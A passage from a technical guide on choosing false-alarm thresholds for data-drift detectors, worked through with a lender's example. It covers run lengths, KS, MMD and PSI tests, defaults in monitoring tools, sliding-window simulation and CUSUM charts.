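| 10,000 days | 2.5 days | 15.1 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by 0.6 days for the larger change and 3.8 days for the smaller one.

The lender's daily test does worse because it discards the evidence from previous days. With the higher threshold (an ARL of about 230 days), it took an average of 2.1 days to detect the rise to 25% and about 20 days to detect the rise to 22%, whereas Lorden's formula gives 1.5 and 8.9 days. Accumulating evidence therefore helps most when the change is small.

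Lorden's formula is an approximation for long ARLs, and it can be far off for short ones. Ramdas proves a bound that holds at any scale. If a detector satisfies the limit on early alarms, and the data have already changed when monitoring starts, then its average delay D satisfies

I × D + ln D + 1 ≥ ln(ARL).

With an ARL of 230 days and the rise to 22%, D must be at least 4.7 days. The daily test averages 20 days, so the best possible average delay for a change at the start is between 4.7 and 20 days.

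### The price of a limit on false alarms for ever

A limit on the ARL still allows every detector to raise a false alarm eventually. A 5% limit on the unlimited-horizon PFA is much stricter. If the company's 40 detectors each have an ARL of 1,000 days, they raise about 15 false alarms a year in total. Under the 5% PFA limit, on average at most two of the 40 would ever raise a false alarm before a real change.

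The stricter limit lengthens the detection delay, and the delay grows the later the change occurs. The false-alarm probabilities of all future days must add up to at most 5%, so days in the distant future can each have only a small share. To detect a change equally well on any day up to day t, the detector can allow a false-alarm probability of only about 0.05/t per day. By the same reasoning as for the ARL, the delay is then roughly ln(t/0.05)/I. For a change on day 1,000, this is 2.7 days for the rise to 25% and 16 days for the rise to 22%, compared with 1.9 and 11.3 days with an ARL of 1,000.

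Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that this growth with ln t is unavoidable, even for a detector given both exact distributions. Some detectors do much worse. In the paper's experiments, one detector's median delay grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 unchanged observations. Before the change, each test for a shift had lowered its running evidence score, which it then had to rebuild. When the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations, the paper's method, which avoids most of this loss, detected it two to five times faster than existing detectors of the same type.

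A limit on the PFA in every window of m successive steps lies between the two. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) notes that, for a suitable m, this is a stronger requirement than a minimum ARL. If the lender allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in any 30 days, and the daily chance is constant, it needs an ARL of about 585 days. The detection delay does not grow with time, and the limit prevents the high rate of early alarms that can occur even when the ARL is long.

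Picking any of these limits by convention would be a mistake, because an ARL can be calculated from costs with Lorden's formula.

### The run length that minimises cost

Let c<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false alarm, r the rate of real shifts per step, and c<sub>D</sub> the cost per step of an undetected shift. If monitoring restarts after each alarm, 1/ARL is roughly the frequency of false alarms, as *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) notes. If real shifts are rare and the detector achieves Lorden's delay, the average cost per step is

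c<sub>F</sub>/ARL + r c<sub>D</sub> ln(ARL)/I.

The derivative with respect to the ARL is −c<sub>F</sub>/ARL² + r c<sub>D</sub>/(I × ARL). Setting it to zero gives the cheapest ARL:

ARL = c<sub>F</sub> I / (r c<sub>D</sub>).

Suppose an investigation costs the lender £200, the share of self-employed applicants jumps to 25% once every 200 days on average, and each day with an undetected jump costs £500. The total cost is lowest at an ARL of 200 × 3.69 / (0.005 × 500) ≈ 295 days, or a false-alarm probability of 0.34% a day. False alarms then cost an average of £0.68 a day and undetected jumps £3.85, for a total of £4.53. At the conventional 5% level, the ARL is 20 days and the total is about £12 a day.

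The answer depends on the costs and on the size of the shift:

| Cost of a false alarm | Shift in the self-employed share | Cost of an undetected day | Cheapest ARL | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 (investigation) | 20% to 25% | £500 | 295 days | 1.5 days |
| £200 (investigation) | 20% to 22% | £100 | 244 days | 9.0 days |
| £5,000 (retraining) | 20% to 25% | £500 | 7,400 days | 2.4 days |

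If every alarm leads to retraining at £5,000, false alarms become 25 times as expensive and the ARL that minimises cost becomes 25 times as long, but the detection delay rises by only 0.9 days. A team that retrains automatically should therefore set a much higher threshold than a team that investigates first.

*Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2020) also weighs false alarms against delay, using a score with a fixed penalty for each false alarm and a penalty for late detection that grows with the delay. In one illustration, the penalty for a false alarm is twice the penalty for missing the shift altogether. But the score has no term for how often shifts happen. Every test stream in the experiments had 120 batches and a shift that began at batch 60, so a detector that scores well there may raise too many false alarms on a stream that shifts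 once in several years.

The lender can only guess r and c<sub>D</sub>, but moderate errors in the resulting ARL add little to the total cost, and an ARL that is too long adds less than one that is too short by the same factor. In the £200 example with the jump to 25%, doubling the best ARL raises the total cost by 3%, and halving it raises the cost by 5%. An ARL ten times too long adds 21%, while one ten times too short doubles the cost. If the lender is unsure, it should choose the longer ARL.

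## Setting the threshold for a single batch comparison

The lender's target is one false alarm in about 295 days, or a 0.34% chance on any day without a change. If it tests 14 features separately, the Bonferroni correction allows each test about 0.024%. To convert these percentages into a threshold on a test statistic, the lender needs the statistic's null distribution, which describes how large the statistic gets by chance when nothing has changed. For some statistics a formula gives this distribution, and for others the lender can approximate it by reshuffling its own data. Many teams instead copy a threshold from a textbook or keep their monitoring tool's default.

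### A formula for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The KS statistic D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, depends only on the order of the values. Replacing every income with its logarithm changes the numbers but not their order, so D stays the same. For this reason D has the same null distribution for every feature with continuous values. With n rows in the batch and m in the reference sample, the threshold for significance level α is approximately

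D = √(ln(2/α) / 2) × √(1/n + 1/m).

For the lender's 30,000 reference rows, this gives:

| Batch size | One feature at 5% | 14 features, 5% a day in total | 14 features, 0.34% a day in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

In the earlier income example, D was 0.07, which gives a p-value of about 0.016 for a batch of 500. The lender would raise an alarm at the 5% level if it tested only income, but not after correcting for 14 features.

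The formula assumes that ties are rare. For a yes/no feature such as self-employment, D is the difference between the two shares. With 500 applicants, a share of 20% has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so the 5% threshold of 0.061 is 3.4 standard deviations away and the real false-alarm rate is 0.07% instead of 5%. The test also detects a jump to 25% on only 28% of days, compared with 78% for the binomial test. For categorical features, a chi-square test is the better choice because the null distribution of D depends on the shares themselves, as Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*.

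### A permutation test for the maximum mean discrepancy

Testing each feature separately misses a change in how features relate to each other, for example when high incomes start to appear with unusually small loans. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It needs a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two rows from 0 to 1. A common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the rows and σ is often the median distance between reference rows. The squared MMD is then

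average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages nearly cancel. Otherwise, rows resemble their own group more than the other, and the result is positive.

The null distribution of this statistic depends on the data, so no single table of thresholds works for every model. A permutation test builds the distribution from the samples themselves:

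1. Compute the statistic S<sub>0</sub> for the real batch and the reference sample.
2. Pool all the rows, shuffle them, and deal out a new "batch" and a new "reference sample" of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic for this random split.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled statistics.
5. Count the number k of shuffled statistics that are at least as large as S<sub>0</sub>. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1).

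The shuffles take little computation because the similarity of two rows stays the same whichever group they land in. The computer calculates all the similarities once, which takes most of the computation, and then only adds them up differently for each shuffle. A batch of 500 and all 30,000 reference rows together form about 465 million pairs, while using a random subset of 2,000 reference rows reduces this to about three million.

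The p-value is valid for any statistic and any sample size, provided that the pooled rows are exchangeable. The real split is then just one more random split, so S<sub>0</sub> is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 statistics. The p-value is at or below α only if at most α(B + 1) of these statistics, counting S<sub>0</sub> itself, are at least as large as S<sub>0</sub>. No more than α(B + 1) of the statistics can rank that high, so the probability that S<sub>0</sub> does, causing a false alarm, is at most α.

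The 1 in the formula counts the real split. Some software leaves it out and uses k/B, which gives a p-value of zero whenever S<sub>0</sub> is larger than the statistic from every shuffle. With 100 shuffles, this happens on about 1% of unchanged days (1 in 101), and a p-value of zero triggers an alarm at any level.

With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles. With 100 shuffles that is 0.0099, which is above the Bonferroni level of 0.05/14 ≈ 0.0036. A lender that ran a permutation test on each feature with 100 shuffles would therefore never raise an alarm, even if every income were suddenly zero. It needs at least 279 shuffles per feature to reach the Bonferroni level. For the 295-day target it needs at least 4,129 per feature, or 294 for a single MMD test on all 14 features together.

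These are minimum numbers of shuffles, and more are better. Suppose the exact p-value, from all possible shuffles, is 0.002. With 279 shuffles, the test raises an alarm only if no shuffled statistic exceeds the real one, which happens 57% of the time. With 2,799 shuffles, up to nine can exceed it, and the test raises an alarm 94% of the time. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, so the only drawback of the extra shuffles is the added computing time.

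A test with a valid threshold can still miss real drift. When Singh raised the age column by up to 20 years in batches of 200, the KS test detected the largest shift on 90% of the drift days, while MMD detected none of the shifts on any day. The default kernel may explain MMD's misses. The Adult Income dataset includes a census weight that is often in the hundreds of thousands, and the listed preprocessing steps do not include rescaling. If the columns kept their original units, adding 20 years to age would barely change the distance between two rows.

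The proof also fails if the rows are not exchangeable, for example when neighbouring days resemble each other. Shuffling whole blocks of days can help.

### Rules of thumb for the population stability index

Banks usually measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a feature into bins and compares the share of the batch in each bin, p<sub>j</sub>, with the share of the reference sample, q<sub>j</sub>:

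PSI = Σ (p<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>) ln(p<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub>).

Every term in the population stability index (PSI) is zero or positive, because the logarithm has the same sign as the difference. According to Potgieter and colleagues, the name and the usual thresholds go back to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis on credit scoring. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 required no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 called for investigation, and a value above 0.25 could mean rebuilding the model. Domino Data Lab's *Analyze data drift* and Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* use 0.2 as the upper limit instead. Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) objects that people use these limits without reference to type I or type II error rates.

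The limits also correspond to large changes. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 25%, the PSI of that feature is only 0.014. The share would have to reach about 34% for a PSI of 0.1, 40% for 0.2 and 43% for 0.25.

When nothing has changed, the PSI has an approximate null distribution:

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²,

where χ² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. The reason is that p<sub>j</sub> and q<sub>j</sub> are then close, so ln(p<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub>) is about (p<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>)/q<sub>j</sub>. The PSI becomes Pearson's chi-square statistic divided by the sample size.

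The mean of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom. With ten bins, the PSI of an unchanged feature therefore averages 9 × (1/n + 1/m). When the reference sample is much larger than the batch, this is about 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.018 for a batch of 500. With a fixed number of bins and no change, average PSI decreases as sample size grows, although Minitab states that PSI tends to increase with sample size.

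The threshold should therefore depend on the batch size. For 14 ten-bin features and a total false-alarm rate of 5% a day, the approximation gives a threshold of 0.49 for a batch of 50, 0.25 (Lewis's limit) for 100, 0.12 for 200 and 0.05 for 500.

Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 limit with a million simulations per setting, using ten equally common bins. When the population had not changed, 23.6% of batches of 50 and 0.9% of batches of 100 exceeded the limit. When the population had shifted, with a true PSI of 0.1, 55% of batches of 50 exceeded it, but only 0.03% of batches of 500 did. By the chi-square approximation, the threshold of 0.05 would detect that shift in almost every batch of 500. Small batches are common in banking, where some portfolios contain fewer than 100 borrowers.

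### Predicted and measured PSI alarms

The chi-square approximation gives a prediction for Singh's PSI experiment, which used ten equal-frequency bins, a limit of 0.2 and 30 unchanged days. The table assumes that a day counts as an alarm day if the PSI of any of the 14 features exceeds the limit, and that the features are independent.

| Batch size | Chance of a false alarm per feature | Predicted alarm days out of 30 | Alarm days in the experiment |
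|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 6.8 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.05% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.0008% | less than 0.01 | 1.6 |

The prediction is right for batches of 50 and much too low for the other batch sizes. Batches of 100 would produce 29 alarm days only if each feature had a false-alarm rate of about 22%.

Part of the gap comes from low counts. If a bin's share falls from 10% to 2% by chance, it adds 0.129 to the PSI because of the logarithm, compared with 0.064 under Pearson's formula. With ten bins and a limit of 0.25, the chi-square approximation predicts false alarms in 18.7% of batches of 50 and 0.3% of batches of 100. The simulated rates are higher, at 23.6% and 0.9%, but a threefold error at 100 is too small to explain the difference between 1.8% and 22%.

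If a bin contains none of the batch, the PSI is infinite because its formula takes the logarithm of zero. Potgieter and colleagues leave such bins out of the sum, which lowers the PSI. Other analysts replace the zero with a small number such as 0.0001. An empty bin that should hold 10% of the data then adds 0.69, enough for an alarm under any of the usual limits. Haas and Sibbald propose a more numerically stable version of the index in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*.

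If each of the ten bins held 10% of the rows, a batch of 100 would rarely leave any of them empty. But many columns of Adult Income are categories converted to numbers, and more than 90% of its rows have a capital gain of zero. Binning cannot divide identical values, so some bins may be very large and others very small. Suppose a feature has one bin with 73% of the rows and nine with 3% each. At least one of the nine is empty in 36% of batches of 100, 9% of batches of 150 and 2% of batches of 200. With 0.0001 in place of zero, each empty bin adds 0.17, and noise in the other bins usually adds the remaining 0.03 needed to reach 0.2. Four independent features like this would produce about 25, 9 and 2 alarm days out of 30 at the three batch sizes, which is close to the measured numbers. This is a possible explanation, but Singh does not report how the code treated empty bins.

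### Problems with the other measurements

In the same experiment, the reported false-alarm rates were low for the KS test, MMD and LSDD, which integrates the squared difference between two estimated densities. Rates are given for each test at a "standard" level of 5% and with a Bonferroni correction, but there are reasons to doubt both sets of numbers.

The paper's false-alarm results are identical with and without the correction, including the standard deviations, for all three tests at all ten batch sizes. A correction cannot add alarms, but a working one should have removed some. Yet the paper reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms. It also gives the corrected level as 0.05/14 ≈ 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

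The counts look more like those of a corrected test. Ten batch sizes, five random seeds and 30 days make 1,500 unchanged days for each test. At 5%, each test should have raised about 74 false alarms, but MMD raised nine and LSDD raised 17. Both tests used 100 permutations, so with the formula (1 + k)/(B + 1) neither could have raised any alarms at 0.007. With k/B, each would raise about 15, close to the reported counts. Both rows may therefore come from the stricter level with the flawed p-value.

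The KS test raised 11 false alarms. It would have raised more than 700 if it had tested 14 independent continuous features at an uncorrected 5% each and an alarm on any one of them had counted. The number is likely lower because the experiment used Alibi Detect, among other libraries. According to Seldon's documentation, Alibi Detect always combines the p-values of separate features with a Bonferroni or false-discovery-rate correction. Ties in the categorical columns would reduce false alarms further.

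Five seeds are also too few to measure rates this low. Each cell covers 150 days across the five seeds, so a reported mean of 0.2 alarm days is a single alarm. A test with a true rate of 1% would raise no alarms in 22% of cells. The "persistent fluctuations" that Singh reports for these tests across batch sizes could therefore be chance. The PSI result for small batches is much stronger, since PSI raised an alarm on all 150 days at batch size 50.

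Each day's batch also came from the same dataset as the reference sample, so some rows appeared in both. The effect is small at these sample sizes, but the overlap can badly distort a threshold when the reference sample is smaller.

### Batches that overlap with the reference sample

Suppose a team sets a threshold by simulation. It draws 500 rows at random from the reference sample, compares them with the full sample as if they were a new batch, and repeats this thousands of times. It then sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the simulated statistics exceed. Each simulated batch looks too similar to the reference sample because its rows come from that sample. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) calls this the window-sharing bias.

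For a difference in means, the size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let the reference sample have N rows with variance σ². The difference between a new batch of n rows and the reference sample has variance σ²(1/n + 1/N). If the n rows come from the reference sample itself, without repeats, the variance is only σ²(1/n − 1/N). The threshold is then too low by a factor of √((N − n)/(N + n)), and real batches exceed it too often:

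| Reference rows | Intended false-alarm rate | Actual rate with batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5% | 5.4% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 26% |

The same overlap has the opposite effect in an evaluation. If the threshold is right but the test batches come from the reference sample, the measured false-alarm rate is too low. In Singh's experiment the variance was at most about 3% too small. That bias is too small to explain the missing KS and MMD alarms, and it makes the excess of PSI alarms slightly harder to explain.

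Cobb and colleagues remove the bias by keeping the two groups separate. For each simulation, they randomly split the N reference rows into a reference sample of N − n rows and a batch of n rows, then compute the statistic. They repeat this B times and set the threshold at the value that a fraction α of the results exceed. In operation, they compare new data with a reference sample of N − n rows, so the sample sizes match those in the simulations. The permutation test also avoids the bias because each shuffle puts every row in only one group.

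Simulating the threshold in advance takes less computation each day than running a permutation test, because the detector only has to compute one statistic. It also allows many more simulations. Cobb and colleagues used 25,000 for a reference sample of 1,000 rows and batches of 25.

### Default thresholds in monitoring tools

Many users never choose a threshold, so the defaults matter. Some tools use a p-value of 0.05 by default, including Alibi Detect and, according to its documentation, the DataEval library's KS detector, which also applies a Bonferroni correction. These thresholds adjust for the batch size, but not for how often the lender tests.

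The Evidently library chooses its drift test based on the size of the reference sample. According to Evidently AI's documentation, if the sample has at most 1,000 rows, the library runs a KS, chi-square or proportion test on each column and flags the column if the p-value is 0.05 or less. With more than 1,000 rows, it flags a column when a distance reaches 0.1. Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift* lists the default distances as the Wasserstein distance divided by the standard deviation for numerical columns and the Jensen–Shannon distance for categorical ones. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon distance behaves roughly like the square root of the PSI when differences are small. The threshold is also 0.1 if users select the PSI.

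Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor also uses 0.1. According to AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*, the monitor's basic method compares this threshold with the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is the KS statistic, and uses no p-value. An alternative method for small samples is based on the two-sample KS test.

The false-alarm rates of these fixed limits depend heavily on the batch size. The table gives approximate rates for one unchanged continuous feature and 30,000 reference rows. The Wasserstein figures are lower bounds because the distance can't be smaller than the gap between the two means. Its false-alarm rate is therefore at least the chance that the means differ by at least 0.1 standard deviations.

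| Batch size | PSI of 0.1, ten bins | Wasserstein distance of 0.1 | Largest cumulative gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | at least 48% | 70% |
| 100 | 35% | at least 32% | 26% |
| 200 | 1.9% | at least 16% | 4% |
| 500 | less than 0.01% | at least 2.7% | 0.01% |

Evidently switches from a p-value to a fixed distance when the reference sample exceeds 1,000 rows. For a batch of 100, adding one row to a reference sample of 1,000 therefore raises the false-alarm rate of a numerical column from about 5% to at least 34%. The fixed distance is more sensible for batches of many thousands, where a p-value would flag differences too small to matter.

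Google's default threshold is so high that false alarms are almost impossible. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives a threshold of 0.3 for every feature. Google Cloud's *Monitor features*, which covers a related service, has the same default and applies it to the largest change in any category's share. On that measure, the share of self-employed applicants would have to rise from 20% to 50% before the lender got an alert. In the earlier cost example, a rise to 25% cost £500 a day.

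Azure Machine Learning uses what Microsoft calls "smart default values" for its metrics and thresholds. Its default reference is recent production data, so a slow drift can enter the reference sample before it triggers an alarm.

NannyML, another open-source library, derives its limit from the user's data. It divides the reference sample into chunks, computes the distance between each chunk and the whole reference sample, and sets the limit at the mean plus three standard deviations (NannyML, *Thresholds*). If the chunks are the same size as later batches, the limit adapts to the batch size automatically. *Source code for nannyml.drift.univariate.calculator* (Nuyttens) applies this default to every method except the chi-square test, which keeps its p-value, and uses the Jensen–Shannon distance as the standard measure. Another NannyML reference page still gives a fixed limit of 0.1 for this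 distance, so users should check which version they run.

Distances are not normally distributed, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean does not give the normal distribution's false-alarm rate of 0.13%. For the Jensen–Shannon distance, the chi-square approximation gives a rate of about 0.3% for a feature with ten bins and 0.9% for a yes/no feature. With 14 independent ten-bin features, the lender would get a false alarm on about 4% of days. It could reach its 295-day target by raising the multiplier from 3 to about 3.9.

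The chunks are also part of the reference sample, so the window-sharing bias applies here too. It is negligible with 60 chunks of 500 rows, but with only ten chunks, the variance of a difference in means is 18% too small.

Some tools add a rule for the whole dataset. Evidently reports dataset drift when half of the columns have drifted. AWS has closed Model Monitor to new customers and recommends templates built on Evidently (*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*), but their defaults differ from Evidently's. One template sends an alert when more than 30% of the features drift, and another when more than 5% do.

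With the lender's 14 features, the 30% rule raises an alarm when at least five are flagged, and the 0.05 rule when at least one is. If all 14 were numerical and independent, and each was falsely flagged at the 2.7% minimum rate for batches of 500, the 0.05 rule would raise a false alarm on at least 31% of days. False alarms would be very rare under the 30% rule unless the features were strongly correlated, but it would miss the partner website that sends monthly incomes instead of annual ones, because that fault affects only one column.

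## Thresholds for detectors that run continuously

If the partner website starts sending monthly incomes one day at nine in the morning, the lender's daily test cannot detect the change before the evening. A detector that checks after every application could raise an alarm within hours. But it needs different thresholds from those used for single batches, because it makes hundreds of checks a day, each on nearly the same data as the one before.

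### A batch test on a sliding window

The simplest continuous detector keeps the latest w rows in a window. When a new row arrives, the detector drops the oldest and repeats the batch test. If the tests were independent, a significance level of 0.001 would give an ARL of 1,000 steps. But successive windows differ in only one row, so if one statistic is below the threshold, the next probably is too. The chance of a first false alarm at each later step is therefore far below 0.001.

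Cobb and Van Looveren measured the effect with the KS test. They drew the reference sample and the stream from the same normal distribution, set the threshold for a level of 0.001, and recorded the time to the first alarm in 250 runs. With 3,000 reference rows, the average run length (ARL) was 11 times the intended 1,000 steps for a window of 100 and 72 times for a window of 500. Adding reference rows did not solve the problem. With a window of 300, the ARL levelled off at about 32 times the target.

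When a detector slides its window one row at a time, the p-value overstates the false-alarm rate per check but understates the rate per block of data. A team that tests separate blocks of 500 rows at the 0.001 level gets a false alarm about once in 500,000 rows. If it slides a 500-row window at the same level, it gets one about every 72,000 rows, seven times as often.

Cobb and Van Looveren treat it as a fault when a detector raises one false alarm in 72,000 steps instead of the intended one in 1,000. The operator was willing to accept more false alarms in exchange for faster detection, but didn't get it. By Lorden's formula, the shortest possible delay is 62% longer at an ARL of 72,000 than at 1,000. In the lender's £200 example, an ARL 72 times longer than the best one would raise the total cost by about half. The operator can't correct the threshold with a fixed factor, because the gap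 between the intended and actual ARL depends on the window, the reference sample, the test statistic and the distribution of the data.

### Simulating the stream in advance

Cobb and colleagues solve this by simulating the overlapping windows as well as the test. The reference sample has N rows and the window has W.

1. Draw 2W − 1 rows at random from the reference sample and line them up as a pseudo-stream. The remaining rows serve as the reference. (This split avoids the window-sharing bias.)
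2. Slide a window of W rows along the pseudo-stream and compute the test statistic at each of its W positions. The resulting series of values is one trajectory.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with new random splits until there are B trajectories.
4. Set the first threshold at the value that a fraction α of the trajectories exceed at the first position, and discard those trajectories.
5. Set the second threshold in the same way, using only the trajectories that remain. Continue to the last position.
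6. During monitoring, use the W thresholds in order for the first W checks, and keep the last one from then on.

Discarding trajectories in steps 4 and 5 mimics a real detector, which only reaches its next check if it hasn't raised an alarm yet. The chance of a false alarm at each step, given none before, is then α, so the run length is geometric with mean 1/α. Few trajectories are lost. With 25,000 trajectories, a window of 25 and a target ARL of 128, about 20,700 remain for the last threshold.

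Cobb and colleagues treat the threshold as constant after W checks, because by then each row in the window has gone through as many earlier checks as it ever will. This is close but not exact, because older windows still have a slight indirect influence through the rows they shared with later ones.

With the MMD statistic, the simulation would normally add up all N² similarities for every trajectory. But the total over all pairs is the same for every split, so the program can compute the sums that involve the short pseudo-stream and find the rest by subtraction. For 1,000 reference rows and 25,000 trajectories, this reduces the work from roughly 25 billion operations to about 26 million.

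Cobb and colleagues compared their thresholds with those of two earlier detectors. The B-statistic detector, which also uses MMD, takes its threshold from a formula that is accurate only for very high thresholds. LSDD-Inc simulates one fixed threshold and ignores the overlap. The table gives the average gap between the intended and the measured ARL, over targets from 128 to 1,024 steps and 50,000 runs per target:

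| Detector | Data from a 20-dimensional normal distribution | Data from a uniform square |
|---|---|---|
| B-statistic | 25.3% | 20.1% |
| LSDD-Inc | 20.2% | 18.7% |
| MMD with simulated thresholds | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| LSDD with simulated thresholds | 1.0% | 1.4% |

On the uniform square, the B-statistic detector's ARL was about 30% too long for a target of 128 and about 30% too short for 1,024. The figures for LSDD-Inc make it look more accurate than it was in its original form, because Cobb and colleagues had to shrink its reference sample. Its original ARLs were so far above the target that the experiments could not finish. The accurate thresholds did not slow detection. When they set the two MMD detectors to the same ARL, both reacted to changes equally fast.

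They also tested the method on tissue scans from a cancer dataset. The reference sample held 20,000 scans from three hospitals, each compressed to 32 numbers, and the stream then switched to scans from a fourth. With a window of 100 scans and a target ARL of 5,000, the measured ARL over 15,000 runs was 4,949. Chance alone produces a difference of about 41 from the target with that many runs, so the difference of 51 is no evidence of a wrong threshold. The alarm came 52.8 scans after the switch on average, when about half the window was from the fourth hospital.

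Later work uses the same kind of simulation for other measures of false alarms. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) simulates the whole monitoring period without a change, records the most extreme statistic in each run, and picks a single cutoff that only a fraction α of the runs cross. This controls the PFA over the period, though the chance of a false alarm may vary from step to step. A Python library described in *gridcp* (2026) can set thresholds to meet either a target ARL or a target PFA. In one example, it sets the threshold for a 5% PFA on streams of 100 steps. The measured rate stays close to 5% on much longer streams because the detector becomes stricter over time.

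Some recent detectors still have no procedure for setting a threshold that gives a chosen average run length (ARL) or probability of false alarm (PFA). *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) compares detectors at similar ARLs and notes that one of them, NEWMA, comes with advice on thresholds but no such procedure.

### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

A sliding window forgets everything older than W rows, so a small change may never produce a large enough statistic. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, adds up small deviations instead. To detect a rise in a mean, it updates a score after each observation X:

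U<sub>t</sub> = max(0, U<sub>t−1</sub> + X<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub> − K),

and raises an alarm when U exceeds a threshold H. Here μ<sub>0</sub> is the mean before the change and K is half the smallest rise worth detecting quickly. Without a change, the score loses K per step on average and keeps returning to zero.

The lender can apply this to its daily count of self-employed applicants. The usual mean is 100 and a rise to 22% would bring it to 110, so K is 5 and each day adds the count minus 105. With H = 37, an alarm might come about like this:

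| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed applicants | 111 | 104 | 116 | 113 | 109 | 117 |
| Score U | 6 | 5 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 40 |

The score passes 37 on day 6, although no single day would have triggered even the lender's lower daily threshold, a gap of 18.

H determines the ARL. For roughly normal data with standard deviation σ, the statistician David Siegmund found a good approximation. With k = K/σ and b = H/σ + 1.166,

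ARL ≈ (e<sup>2kb</sup> − 2kb − 1) / (2k²).

For the lender's chart this gives about 590 days. A second chart that detects falls has the same ARL, so the pair raises a false alarm about every 295 days, which is the lender's target. The charts detect a rise to 22% after about eight days on average. The daily test with the higher threshold took about 20 days and raised more false alarms.

The formula also shows that the time between false alarms depends strongly on σ. If the daily count has a standard deviation of 12 instead of 8.9, the same H = 37 produces a false alarm every 43 days. K and H therefore need to be chosen relative to the variation in the data.

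Machine-learning papers often use the Page–Hinkley test, which tracks the running total of X − μ<sub>0</sub> − K and raises an alarm when the total rises more than H above its lowest value. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that this is mathematically the same as CUSUM. In quality control, μ<sub>0</sub> is a target or an estimate from earlier data, whereas drift-detection users usually set it to the average of all observations so far, including the latest, and pay little attention to σ.

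Using a running average of the stream as μ<sub>0</sub> works poorly early on and after a change. After five days, the lender's average count would have a standard deviation of 4, almost as large as K. If the share of self-employed applicants rose to 22% after 20 days, the average would climb to 105 over the next 20 days, and the score would stop growing. The lender should instead fix μ<sub>0</sub> from its 30,000 reference rows.

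### Limits that move with the data

A single H is not enough when each observation has its own distribution. Franck and colleagues monitor whether a model's predicted probabilities remain accurate. If the lender's model gives many loans a 10% chance of default, about 10% of them should default. Their CUSUM chart compares the hypothesis that the probabilities are accurate with a specific alternative, for example that the odds of default have doubled.

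Doubling the odds of default raises a 10% chance to 18.2%. If such a loan defaults, the score rises by ln(0.182/0.1) ≈ 0.60, and if the borrower repays, it falls by about 0.10. For a loan with a 50% chance of default, the changes are +0.29 and −0.41. The size of the score's random fluctuations therefore depends on the mix of loans, so the false-alarm rate under a fixed threshold H would vary with that mix.

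The chart therefore calculates a new limit at every step. It simulates repayment or default for the current loans 5,000 times, using the model's own probabilities. It adds each result to a score drawn from the simulated scores that stayed below the previous limit, then sets the new limit at the value that a fraction α of the new scores exceed. The conditioning is the same as in the method of Cobb and colleagues, but the chart needs no reference sample because the null hypothesis already specifies the distribution of the outcomes.

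With α = 0.005, the ARL should be 200. In eight simulated settings it was between 205 and 234, and longest with only one outcome per step. Franck and colleagues attribute the gap to the discreteness of the data. The ARL was at most 17% too long, a small drawback given that the limits adapt to any mix of predictions. When the odds doubled, the chart with one outcome per step took 37 steps on average to raise an alarm. But the chart needs the true outcomes, which the lender gets years late.

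An older detector called ECDD, which Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, monitors a classifier's errors in a similar spirit. X is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and a moving average gives recent predictions more weight:

Z<sub>t</sub> = 0.8 Z<sub>t−1</sub> + 0.2 X<sub>t</sub>.

The detector raises an alarm when Z exceeds the average error rate so far by more than L standard deviations of Z. The L that produces a given ARL depends on the error rate, which the detector has to estimate as it runs. Ross and colleagues simulated many error rates in advance and fitted a formula for L to the results, so the detector can calculate a new L after every example. At an error rate of 10% and a target ARL of 400, the formula gives L ≈ 3.36, so the detector raises an alarm when Z exceeds 0.44. Three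 errors in a row are enough if Z starts at its average of 0.1.

A competing detector tuned to an average run length (ARL) of 600 on one synthetic stream had an ARL of 285 on another stream, with the same classifier and settings.

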